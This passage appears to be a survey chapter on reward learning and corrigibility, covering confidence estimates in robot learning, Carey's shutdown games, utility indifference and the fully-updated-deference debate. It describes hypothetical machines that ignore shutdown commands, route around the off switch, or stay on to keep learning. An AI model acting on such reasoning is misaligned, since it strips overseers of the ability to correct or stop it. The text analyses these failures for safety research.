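The obedience check separates orders that some hypothesis could justify from orders that none could. Situational confidence is a more gradual measure that uses the rationality coefficient β.

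Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed treating β as a measure of how well the robot's model is working, not of how rational the person is. Their robot is a small quadcopter that has to stay clear of someone walking through a room. If the person steps around a coffee spill the robot does not know about, a robot with a fixed high β keeps predicting that she will walk straight to her goal. Their robot instead assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities as she moves. The detour makes low values more probable, so the robot's predictions spread out and it gives her more room. Between updates, the robot also evens out the probabilities slightly so that older observations count for less.

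Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared a robot that updated β with robots whose β was fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked around the spill, the updating robot kept farther away from them and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination that was not on the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the updating robot was several seconds faster. With a complete model, the three performed about equally well. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work.

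The quadcopter can check its forecasts against the person's next steps, but a reward learner cannot check an inferred objective this way. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to inferring objectives from the corrections people make by pushing a robot arm. Their 2020 paper extended it to full demonstrations.

### Confidence from a demonstration

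In a demonstration, the person guides the arm along a trajectory x. Φ(x) totals each feature along the trajectory, such as the distance from the table, and θ · Φ(x) is the cost to the person, so lower is better. Bobu and colleagues model the demonstration as

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(x)) / ∫ exp(−β θ · Φ(x̄)) dx̄

where the integral covers every trajectory x̄ that she might have shown. The robot then updates its belief b about θ and β together:

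b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Because β multiplies θ, doubling one and halving the other leaves the likelihood unchanged. This protects the maximum-likelihood learner from a wrong β, but here it would make β meaningless. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at 1, so β alone represents how closely the demonstration fits a hypothesis.

The size of the update depends on β. At β = 0, every trajectory is equally likely under every θ, so the demonstration doesn't change the belief about θ. At a high β, one hypothesis can explain the demonstration far better than the others and receive most of the probability. The fit determines how much the learner trusts the person, so the learner doesn't have to decide this in advance.

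Suppose the delivery assistant watches an owner choose among a cheap van, a fast courier and a padded crate that is neither cheap nor fast. An owner who wants low cost values the van at 1 and the others at 0, and an owner who wants speed values only the courier. Suppose also that β is either 3 or 0 and that the four combinations of goal and β start out equally likely.

| Owner's choice | Low cost, β = 3 | Speed, β = 3 | β = 0 (either objective) |
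|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Padded crate | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

Choosing the van raises the total probability of low cost from 0.5 to 0.77. Choosing the crate leaves it at 0.5 but raises the probability of β = 0 to 0.88. A learner with β fixed at 3 would also assign equal probability to low cost and speed after the crate is chosen, but its belief would not show that both explain the choice badly.

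A robot can raise an alarm when the most probable β is below some threshold under every θ. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone might then stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections might discard an input it cannot explain and carry on. They also suggest that a planner could multiply each hypothesis's cost by its β, so that the best-supported parts of the task count most.

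Milli and colleagues recommend that a robot follow the person's instructions rather than its own estimate when it appears to lack a feature. The robot arm instead discards a push it cannot explain, keeping its previous estimate and no longer learning from the person. This is sensible if the push was an accident, but if the person was trying to convey something outside the hypothesis space, the robot continues to pursue the objective they tried to correct.

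### Confidence from a push

A joint belief over θ and β takes too long to compute while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, which also moves it closer to the table. A robot whose model includes the table but not her body might infer that she wants the arm lower. But she could have lowered it with less effort by pushing straight down.

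The robot estimates the trajectory x_D that would result from her push u, and then finds u*, the smallest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where ‖u‖² measures the size of her push, λ is the weight on her effort and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. The bracket is her wasted effort, so doubling it halves β̂.

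The next step turns β̂ into a probability that the push makes sense in terms of features the robot knows about. The researchers collect pushes whose purpose they know, and fit one distribution of β̂ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. The robot then updates its weights:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α × c × (Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

Here x_R is the trajectory the robot was following, α is a step size, and c is the probability that the push was explained, given β̂ and the resulting change in features. If c = 1, this is the ordinary update, which treats every push as explained, and if c = 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

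Calibration is a weak point. Bobu and colleagues use one setting for how much random change in the features to expect from an unexplained push. If the setting is too low or too high, the robot never detects misspecification. They chose it using the labelled pushes and could not automate the choice.

### Tests with a robot arm

For the demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypothesis space had three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

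| What people tried to do | Could the robot represent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right objective for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body | No | Low β under every hypothesis |
| Keep away from their own body, from a different start | No | High β on "avoid the laptop" for some demonstrations, low β for others |
| Keep close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right objective from all 12 together |

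The first two cases went as Bobu and colleagues hoped. In the third, some people happened to keep the cup away from the laptop while keeping it away from themselves. The robot confidently inferred the wrong objective, so it gave no warning when it should have. Its confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations, because other people had taken a short path that ignored the laptop.

The fourth case shows that a wrong model of human behavior can look like a missing objective. The feature was the sum of the cup's distances from the table along the whole path, so the optimal demonstration lowers the cup to table height immediately and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise to the robot even though the robot had the right feature. More demonstrations helped here too.

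For the corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. Bobu and colleagues then varied which features the robot's model included and recomputed β̂. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features in the model, so a robot that treated every push as reliable would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

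Bobu and colleagues then compared a fixed β with an estimated one in a study of 12 people and four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot knew the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The researchers measured regret, the gap in features between what the robot did and what it should have done. Regret was significantly lower with an estimated β when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but did not differ detectably when it had the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

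These results are good evidence that the method limits damage, at least for a few simple features. The robot did not learn the missing objective, but it also did not learn something else in its place. The researchers could label each push as explained or unexplained because they had told participants which objective to teach. A robot in someone's home would have no such labels for the person's own wishes. Bobu and colleagues argue that the principle could apply to other kinds of input, including written reward functions, but they tested it only on demonstrations and pushes.

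### What a low β leaves open

A low β under every hypothesis means the learner's model fits the person poorly, but it does not show which part is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong human model.

Two owners each place three orders with the delivery assistant. One wants unbroken goods and chooses the padded crate every time. The other pays no attention and chooses the van, the courier and the crate once each. With the same starting beliefs as before, the probability of β = 0 rises to more than 0.99 for the first owner and to 0.95 for the second. Both would set off an alarm, but the assistant needs a new hypothesis only for the first owner and just has to be more patient with the second.

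The first owner's choices all depart in the same direction, while the second owner's are scattered, a difference that β does not capture. Persistent departure in one direction is therefore better evidence of a systematic cause than a low β alone. But the cause could still be in the human model. The first owner may choose the crate because it comes first on the order form, and adding a hypothesis about fragile goods would then be a mistake.

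A low β also does little to reveal a wrong prior. If the true objective is in the hypothesis space and the human model is right, the person's behaviour fits that objective well, so β under that objective is high, however small its prior probability was. The learner therefore gets no warning and has to rely on further evidence to outweigh the prior.

A more flexible hypothesis space also leads to more missed alarms, which Bobu and colleagues regard as a fundamental problem. They propose using more varied data, since a wrong hypothesis that explains one demonstration is unlikely to explain many different ones. Repeating the same kind of demonstration would not help much. If everyone had kept the cup away from the laptop while avoiding their own body, the robot would only have become more confident in the wrong objective.

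### Asking about neglected features

Recent work tries to narrow the ambiguity by replacing the single β with one for each feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model a demonstration τ as

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where βᵢ represents how carefully the person attended to feature i. Here θ is a reward, so there is no minus sign. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, she may not care about the laptop (θᵢ near 0), or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (βᵢ near 0). Only the product of the two enters the formula, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations.

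The robot first looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide how much variation counts as a lot, the researchers simulate people who attend to a feature and people who ignore it, and record the spread in each case. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that account for it. It assigns that feature a high βᵢ in the new demonstrations and a low βᵢ in the old ones.

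Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a physical robot arm. Some requests for demonstrations named the neglected feature, some followed a display of what the robot had learned so far, and some gave no guidance. Learned rewards improved slightly after requests that named the feature (by 0.021 on a normalised scale) and got slightly worse after the other two kinds (by 0.016 and 0.018). The difference came largely from the change in βᵢ. Without that change, demonstrations given after requests that named the feature also made the reward worse, and when the researchers applied the change to all three kinds, the differences were no longer significant.

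The study did not test whether the robot could distinguish indifference from inattention. Participants knew all four objectives from the start, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all.

In the later work on reshaping the prior, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. In a study with 12 people, both the reshaped prior and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. The researchers again gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, the robot had to work out the list itself and sometimes included a feature that the person had taught well. Reshaping the prior then discarded good information, and the robot performed worse until the person's answers replaced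 that information.

Both methods also assume that the list of candidate features includes everything the person cares about. They use a language model to pick the features that a typical person would consider relevant, which is itself a prior about human wishes. In the demonstration method, the robot never asks about a feature that the language model has ruled out, so someone with an unusual concern might never be asked about it.

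## The case that the learner cannot find its own error

The obedience check and the confidence estimates both rely on the features, actions and probabilities that programmers gave the learner. Carey objects that a mistake in any of these can disable the check along with the learning. His argument concerns shutdown commands, which people need most when everything else has failed. He uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. The off-switch game is an example. Carey asks whether such a machine stays corrigible, meaning roughly that it lets people correct it or switch it off, when its code contains an error.

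### A sign error

In the first game, a machine chooses between a risky plan and a safe one on a person's behalf. The safe plan is worth 1 to her. The risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes her wishes and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. She knows θ and tells the machine which plan to follow. The machine assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and a random one otherwise.

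In 90% of cases the machine has the correct reward formula. In the other 10%, a programmer got a sign wrong and the formula reads 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine therefore values the risky plan at 2 or 54, both better than 1, and follows it whatever she orders. Her order is evidence about θ, but such evidence cannot correct a mistake in how θ determines reward. The error is in the hypothesis space, because the machine has no hypothesis under which the risky plan is harmful.

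In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers the average value of the game by 2.5. Even if every other case goes as well as possible, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so it is negative whatever orders she gives.

Carey then adds a shutdown command, worth 0, which the person can give once the machine has started on the risky plan. The command alone changes nothing, because the faulty machine gives continuing an expected value of 2 or 54, which is more than 0, and so it continues. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the command, the person can gain on average by ordering the safe plan and shutting the machine down if it starts on the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a sound machine and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She could raise this to 1.45 by allowing the risky plan whenever θ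 is 0.

The 10% error rate is only an illustration, and the game is a loss partly because the rate is so high. If the rate is q, the best possible average is 1.5 − 25.5q without the hard-coded command and 1.5 − 0.5q with it. Below a rate of about 5.9%, the game is worth playing even without the command. But the command adds 25q to the average, so it is worth having at any error rate.

Carey writes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem if the game were changed slightly. In the first game, the prior would have to be very wrong. Suppose the formula is correct and the machine assumes that the person names the wrong plan 0.5% of the time. An order to follow the safe plan then multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199, so the machine ignores the order only if its prior for θ = 1 was below about one in 10,000. If the person could repeat the order once, and her mistakes were independent, the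 prior would have to be below about one in two million, whereas no number of orders would correct the sign error.

### Routing around the button

A hard-coded command works only if the machine cannot avoid the point at which the person can give it. Carey's next game adds a second route to the risky plan that bypasses this point. Continuing is best according to the faulty machine's formula, so it expects the person to let it continue. But it also expects her to make an occasional mistake, and it would lose the payoff if she shut it down by mistake. It therefore takes the bypass, and the game again ends in a loss.

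The programmers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but a sound machine would also shut down to get it, and the person would get nothing from either machine. Utility indifference, a subtler patch that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates the machine for shutting down with the reward it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version, the machine gets this compensation only once it has reached the button. If the bypass yields slightly less reward than the ordinary route, the faulty machine goes to the button, where the person can stop it. If the bypass yields slightly more, perhaps because the machine can reuse the button's hardware, the machine takes the bypass and the person can't stop it.

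Programmers could instead keep the machine exactly indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, but its choice would then often be undefined. If they broke ties in the person's favour, the machine would defer to her whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

The theorems in Hadfield-Menell et al. and Milli et al. do not apply to these games, because the faulty machine's posterior starts out wrong and does not converge on the truth.

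### An error the obedience check misses

The obedience check would catch the sign error if the game were repeated. When θ is 1, the person keeps ordering the safe plan, which is not the best plan under the faulty formula for either value of θ, so every order is evidence against the model. The check would miss the error in Carey's counterexample, where the machine represents two different actions as the same one. The person repeatedly orders the better action, but the machine always carries out the worse one. It predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the machine never obeys the command.

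The delivery assistant would have this fault if its software listed padded and unpadded vans as a single option, "van", and always booked the unpadded one. An owner who wants unbroken goods orders the padded van every morning, and the assistant's records show that it predicted "van" and she ordered "van". No calculation from those records would reveal the problem, but the owner could find it by looking at an invoice.

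Carey concludes that a shutdown command should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. He calls for a small module, ideally simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that watches for the command and overrides everything else. Even if other parts of the system are badly wrong, the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL but does not build one. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the research, adds that even a learned utility function needs further lines of defence.

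Some later proposals also separate deference from learning what humans want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires a machine that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the reward for deference separate from the reward for the task.

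### Sound learners that stop deferring

A learner with correct beliefs can also stop deferring if its situation differs slightly from the off-switch game. Garber and colleagues showed this for a learner with private information, but simpler changes have the same effect.

The original game lasts one round. Suppose it lasts 100, one each morning, and on the first morning the delivery assistant proposes the van and the owner tells it to switch off. The assistant learns that the van is worse than nothing. In a one-round game it would have no reason to stay on, but with 99 mornings left it may still discover that she values the courier, so it ignores the command and proposes the courier the next day. The owner can restore the incentive to obey by having a third reply, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ending the game. The assistant can then infer from an order to switch off that nothing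 it could propose is worth having.

Questions also take up the owner's time. In Neth's example of a user who very probably wants the hotel, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking outright, so the assistant stops asking if the burden of a question outweighs that gain. Long plans make asking less useful, because people judge them less reliably than single actions, and the assistant has reason to give less weight to unreliable answers. Asking about one small step at a time makes the answers more reliable but requires many more questions.

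Neth adds that a machine might not value information at all. The theorem about free information assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer to avoid evidence because it can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine that accounted for its own limits would give some probability to updating incorrectly.

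A machine that values information may still not do what it is told. If the hotel user's answers misrepresent her wishes 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, because the assistant books the hotel whatever she says. Neth calls an incentive to listen without an incentive to obey "cold comfort".

These failures differ in how much harm they do. The delivery assistant refuses to switch off but does drop the proposal its owner rejected, whereas the hotel assistant goes ahead with a booking its user has refused. In Neth's high-stakes example, taken from Russell, a machine is confident enough to stop climate change without asking first, and its method permanently turns the sky orange.

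### Fully updated deference

Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction only while it expects to learn something from the correction that it could not learn as well another way. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, a reference article on AI alignment, argues that uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for corrigibility.

The article imagines an AI that considers three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, each with probability 1/3. No outcome scores well on all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right and would score fairly well on it if left to themselves. When the AI starts to pursue U₁, its programmers move towards the off switch, so it concludes that U₁ is wrong and assigns a probability of 1/2 each to U₂ and U₃.

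Suppose the AI scores 1 if it pursues the right function and 0 if it pursues the wrong one, and people acting alone score 0.7. Suppose also that what people really want is a fourth function, V, which the AI has never considered.

| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | AI's estimate | Value under V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue U₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pursue an even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
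| Shut down | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stay on, learn which is right, pursue it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the last option, the AI shuts down even though it rates people as less capable than itself. That behavior is the argument for giving it uncertainty. With the last option, it stays on. In practice, gathering evidence would lower its payoff, but the AI still refuses to shut down as long as it expects to end up with more than 0.7.

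*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the argument, gives a deliberately absurd example. An AI believes that people want the universe filled with either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When people try to stop it, it asks their favourite colour, is told red, and makes red paperclips.

The AI has a reason to protect itself even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do better than people would. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that *The Off-Switch Game* raises a similar possibility, in which a machine with another source of the same information disables its switch, learns, and only then decides what to do.

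Arbital argues that an AI built to believe it cannot find out which function is right would also lose its reason to defer. The AI shuts down only if it believes that people would act differently, and well, under each function, in which case it could learn which function is right by watching them. If people would act the same way under every remaining function and still do well by all of them, the AI could probably find something that does even better by all of them. If no evidence could settle the question, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions, as if that average were its fixed goal.

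If programmers try to replace the AI's prior with one that would lead to a different final goal, the AI has a reason to resist, much as it would resist a change to a fixed goal. The programmers would like the AI to treat an attempted shutdown as a sign that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken the attempt into account. Arbital leaves this as an open problem, because an ordinary learner updates on the attempt and then trusts the result.

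### Is it only a wrong prior?

A natural objection is that the example depends on a misspecified prior. The AI gives V a probability of zero, and any learner that does this will fail. If the true function is one of the three, the refusal to shut down looks much less worrying. Suppose people want U₂. Staying on to learn this is worth 1 to them and shutting down is worth 0.7, so the AI serves them better by resisting shutdown. If it has overestimated how well it would do, the error is in its judgement of its own abilities and has little to do with having finished learning.

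Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley centre that developed assistance games such as CIRL. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, he writes that the AI in the example could be certain of its very bad goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. He expects a learner with a weak prior to act cautiously and ask permission while it still has something to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replies that a learner stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen before it is certain, and that it can foresee this point. He also argues that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write would settle on an average far from human values. Correction would be unnecessary if the rule were perfect, but an AI would still refuse it if the rule were slightly wrong.

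Russell also argues that a small error might be harmless. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that gives people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than on their own. But this defines a small error by its effects, and errors that look small by other measures can have large effects. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single sign, which changes the result from 1 to −50. According to the blog post, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct.

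In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the off-switch paper, said that people arguably need no off switch if the designers set up the inference correctly and the machine's uncertainty has truly gone. He added that if preferences drift over time, there may always be more to learn from people. But he did not think that building current systems as assistance games would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because their inference methods could not track the necessary uncertainty. He thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that behave fully rationally in the limit.

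### The difficulty of getting the prior right

If the example is only about a wrong prior, designers still have to write a correct one. Christiano explains why this may be most of the work in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and he considers even this version wide open.

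A perfectly accurate model of the person would let a machine imitate her, mistakes included. To make better decisions than she does, the machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and it cannot learn this by predicting her more accurately. Hadfield-Menell gave an example of this difficulty on AXRP. A pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone will do might be anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for a tic they dislike, and an observer cannot tell which without assuming something about what is good for the person.

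A more modest hope is that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that each generation of machines has a model of people good enough for the decisions it makes, even if no model is right in the limit. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error have been good enough for narrow tasks and could work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was never well defined than to answer it.

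Some experiments support the hope. Hong and colleagues tested several biases in different environments and analysed real human behaviour. They consistently found that the error in the inferred reward fell as the human model came closer to the person's actual behaviour. However, they set aside cases where several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, which are the cases that worry Christiano.

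### Which errors leave a trace

The sceptics are right that no guarantee of deference holds under every possible error. A programmer can always make a mistake that causes a learner to misread the evidence it is supposed to respond to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Neth describes the resulting dilemma, in which proofs from strong assumptions give interesting guarantees but the assumptions may not hold for real machines, while proofs from weak assumptions apply widely but establish little.

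But some errors do leave evidence inside the learner. In Carey's first game, when θ is 1 and the person orders the safe plan, the faulty machine's own model gave that order a probability below 0.5%. If she then orders a shutdown, that order is about as improbable. The machine treats both orders as information about θ, because nobody programmed it to treat improbable orders as evidence that its formula is wrong. A programmer could add that check without knowing where the error was. It would not help with the two merged actions, because there the orders match the predictions exactly.

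A surprising order may be a mistake or a sign of a missing feature. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the right response depends on how well the designers think they have identified the features that matter. Where they have probably identified them well, as with a self-driving car, he would let the machine weigh orders against its own estimates. In other cases, he would have it simply obey, at least for a long initial period.

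## Would a wrong model look wrong to the learner?

Bayes' rule does not flag data that are improbable under the learner's whole model. It divides by their probability, P(D), so the posterior adds up to one whether P(D) is a half or one in a billion. The blog post *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model* gives an example. A statistician believes that a quantity is about 0, give or take 1, and then measures it as 10, give or take 1. The calculation returns 5, give or take 0.7, with no warning that 5 is far from both the prior estimate and the measurement. The prior, the model of the measurement, or both may be wrong.

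Box (1982) argued that science alternates between two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. He thought Bayes' rule completely solves estimation and can help compare rival models. But it works within the model it starts from, so the most essential part of criticism requires comparing the observed data with other data the model could have produced. Statisticians call this a predictive check. According to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), data that pass the check are consistent with the model, and if the data fail, the model cannot adequately generate data like them. The robot researchers who use a low β as a warning are doing something similar.

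### The prior predictive check

George Box had set out the idea two years earlier in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), which splits a Bayesian model into a predictive part for criticism and a posterior part for estimation. For data y and unknowns θ,

p(y, θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y)

The factor p(y) is the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible data set, averaged over the prior. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) describes an overall check that uses this distribution to calculate the probability, before any data arrived, of getting data at least as improbable as those observed. If that probability is very small, the posterior describes a model "of questionable relevance". Because the overall check does not show what is wrong, Bailey and Box prefer to choose a feature of the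 data that would reveal a particular fault and compare it with its own predicted distribution.

Suppose the delivery assistant's owner says "cost" on ten mornings in a row, and the assistant treats the messages as independent, given what she wants. The natural feature to check is the number of "cost" messages. Ten out of ten is the highest possible count, so the probability of a count at least this high is just the probability of ten. With the original figures it is

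0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The table compares this with two other versions of the assistant. In all of them, an owner who wants low cost says "cost" with probability 0.9.

| Prior for low cost | Probability that an owner who wants speed says "cost" | Probability of ten "cost" messages | Belief in low cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
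| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0035 | Above 0.999 |

With the original figures, ten identical messages are not unusual. The assistant's belief that the owner wants low cost rises slowly and passes one half on the eighth morning, when the assistant first sends the van. If owners who want speed say "cost" only one time in ten, a single message should have been enough for it to send the van. In that case, the wrong human model has led the assistant to send seven unwanted couriers without triggering an alarm.

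With a figure of 0.95, repeating the instruction lowers the assistant's belief that the owner wants low cost. The assistant now assumes that owners who want speed are slightly more likely to say "cost" than owners who want low cost, so each "cost" message multiplies the odds on low cost by 0.9/0.95, and ten of them reduce the belief from 0.3 to 0.20. Only the word "speed" would raise it, by doubling the odds. Ten "cost" messages are also the most probable data the assistant could have received, so no check on the number of such messages could flag them.

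The assistant with a prior of 0.01 starts out much further from the truth, but its human model is sound. Each "cost" message multiplies the odds on low cost by 4.5, and the assistant sends the van from the fourth morning. The check also fires, since a probability of 0.0035 is below any usual threshold. When the human model is sound, then, the same messages expose a bad prior and outweigh it, so the owner has little further need of the warning when it comes. The messages neither correct nor expose a human model in which people routinely misstate their wishes. They would look improbable only if every hypothesis with a substantial prior made them improbable, and they are ordinary under the hypothesis "she wants speed but says cost".

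An alarm doesn't prove that the prior is wrong, either. If one owner in a hundred wants low cost, the prior of 0.01 is correct, and about 3.5 owners in every thousand will say "cost" ten times in a row. To test the prior, the operators would have to see how often the alarm goes off across many owners.

Bailey and Box found a further difficulty with yes/no data and vague priors. Suppose the assistant expresses its ignorance of how often an owner will say "cost" by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each count from zero to ten then has a probability of 1/11, so no count can be surprising. Another common way to express ignorance is to spread the prior evenly over the logarithm of the odds. In the limit, this prior predicts that an owner will say the same thing every morning, so a single exception discredits the model. The statistician A. P. Dawid had raised this case as an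 objection to the whole approach, and Bailey and Box replied that the predictions make sense for any prior short of the limit. Even so, their analysis leaves the check very sensitive to how one expresses ignorance.

### Checking after the update

Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, urged Bayesians to add frequency calculations to their tools. One of them became the posterior predictive check, which Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, developed into a general method. It updates the model on the data first and then asks whether the updated model could have produced them. For a chosen feature T, the posterior predictive p-value is

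p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y is the observed data, and y_rep is the data that would appear if the same experiment were run again with the same unknown θ. In practice, the statistician draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates a data set from it, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which T is at least as large as in the observed data.

Gelman and colleagues also let the feature depend on θ, so that it can measure the distance from the data to the model itself instead of to the model's best fit. They were motivated by a brain scan in which an image was estimated from about six million gamma-ray counts sorted into 22,464 bins. A standard measure of misfit was about 30,000, and anything above roughly 23,000 was enough to reject the model. A score of 22,000 or 20,000 from an improved model would be harder to interpret. A whole image is flexible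 enough to fit much of the noise, so even a score that looks good might be too high.

For the delivery assistant, the p-value for ten "cost" messages is 0.25 with the original figures, 0.55 with the figure of 0.95 and 0.35 with the prior of 0.01, so the check never flags a problem. This is reasonable for the prior of 0.01, because the ten messages have already corrected the belief and the updated model is fine. But anyone who ran only this check would never learn that the assistant had started with such a poor prior.

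The known weakness of the method is that it uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. Before the update, the measurement of 10 lies about 7.1 standard deviations from the predicted value. The update moves the prediction halfway towards the measurement, which then lies only 4.1 standard deviations away. That is still enough to raise an alarm, but a smaller conflict could go undetected. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, describe such p-values as conservative, meaning that they raise too few alarms. They list several remedies, including calibrating the p-value on simulated data and testing the model on data held back from the fit. Gelman and colleagues are less interested in formally testing whether the model is true than in learning how and where it departs from the data,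 and they recommend plotting the comparison over reporting a p-value alone.

Using the same data to update and to check weakens the check, but holding data back would not help the owner here, because the messages fit the wrong human model well. If the assistant updates on the first five mornings and then predicts the next five, it gives five more "cost" messages a probability of 0.44 with the original figures and 0.73 with the figure of 0.95.

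A different owner could reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose she wants speed, says so plainly, and says "cost" on only three mornings out of ten. With the original figures, the probability of three or fewer is about 0.0006 before the update and 0.0009 after it, so both checks flag a problem. Saying "speed" that often would be very unlikely under either hypothesis. The evidence against the figure of 0.8 therefore comes from owners who want speed, but the figure harms owners who want low cost, and their messages look normal.

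### Conflict between the prior and the data

The prior predictive check tests the prior and the human model together. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) separates the prior from the "sampling model" because problems in each need different responses. For a reward learner, the sampling model is the human model together with the hypothesis space. More data can outweigh a poor prior, but a wrong sampling model can only be repaired by changing it.

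Evans and Moshonov's method splits the data into two parts. The first is the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information in the data about which hypothesis is true. For the ten messages, this is the number that said "cost". The second is the remaining details, here the order of the messages. Evans and Moshonov prove that once the summary is known, the probabilities of these details do not depend on the prior. The details can therefore test the sampling model, and if it passes, the summary can test the prior. This test for conflict adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all summaries no more probable than the observed one.

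The choice of summary matters a good deal. If Box's overall check covers the exact sequence of messages instead of the count, it gives the assistant with a prior of 0.01 a value of 0.33, which raises no suspicion. Ten "cost" messages in a row is an improbable sequence, but so is almost every one of the hundreds of mixed sequences. For the count, the Evans–Moshonov check gives 0.007. *A limit result for the prior predictive* also concludes that Box's overall check is not appropriate for checking a prior. With the original figures the check gives 0.43, and with the figure of 0.95 it gives 1, the least suspicious value possible.

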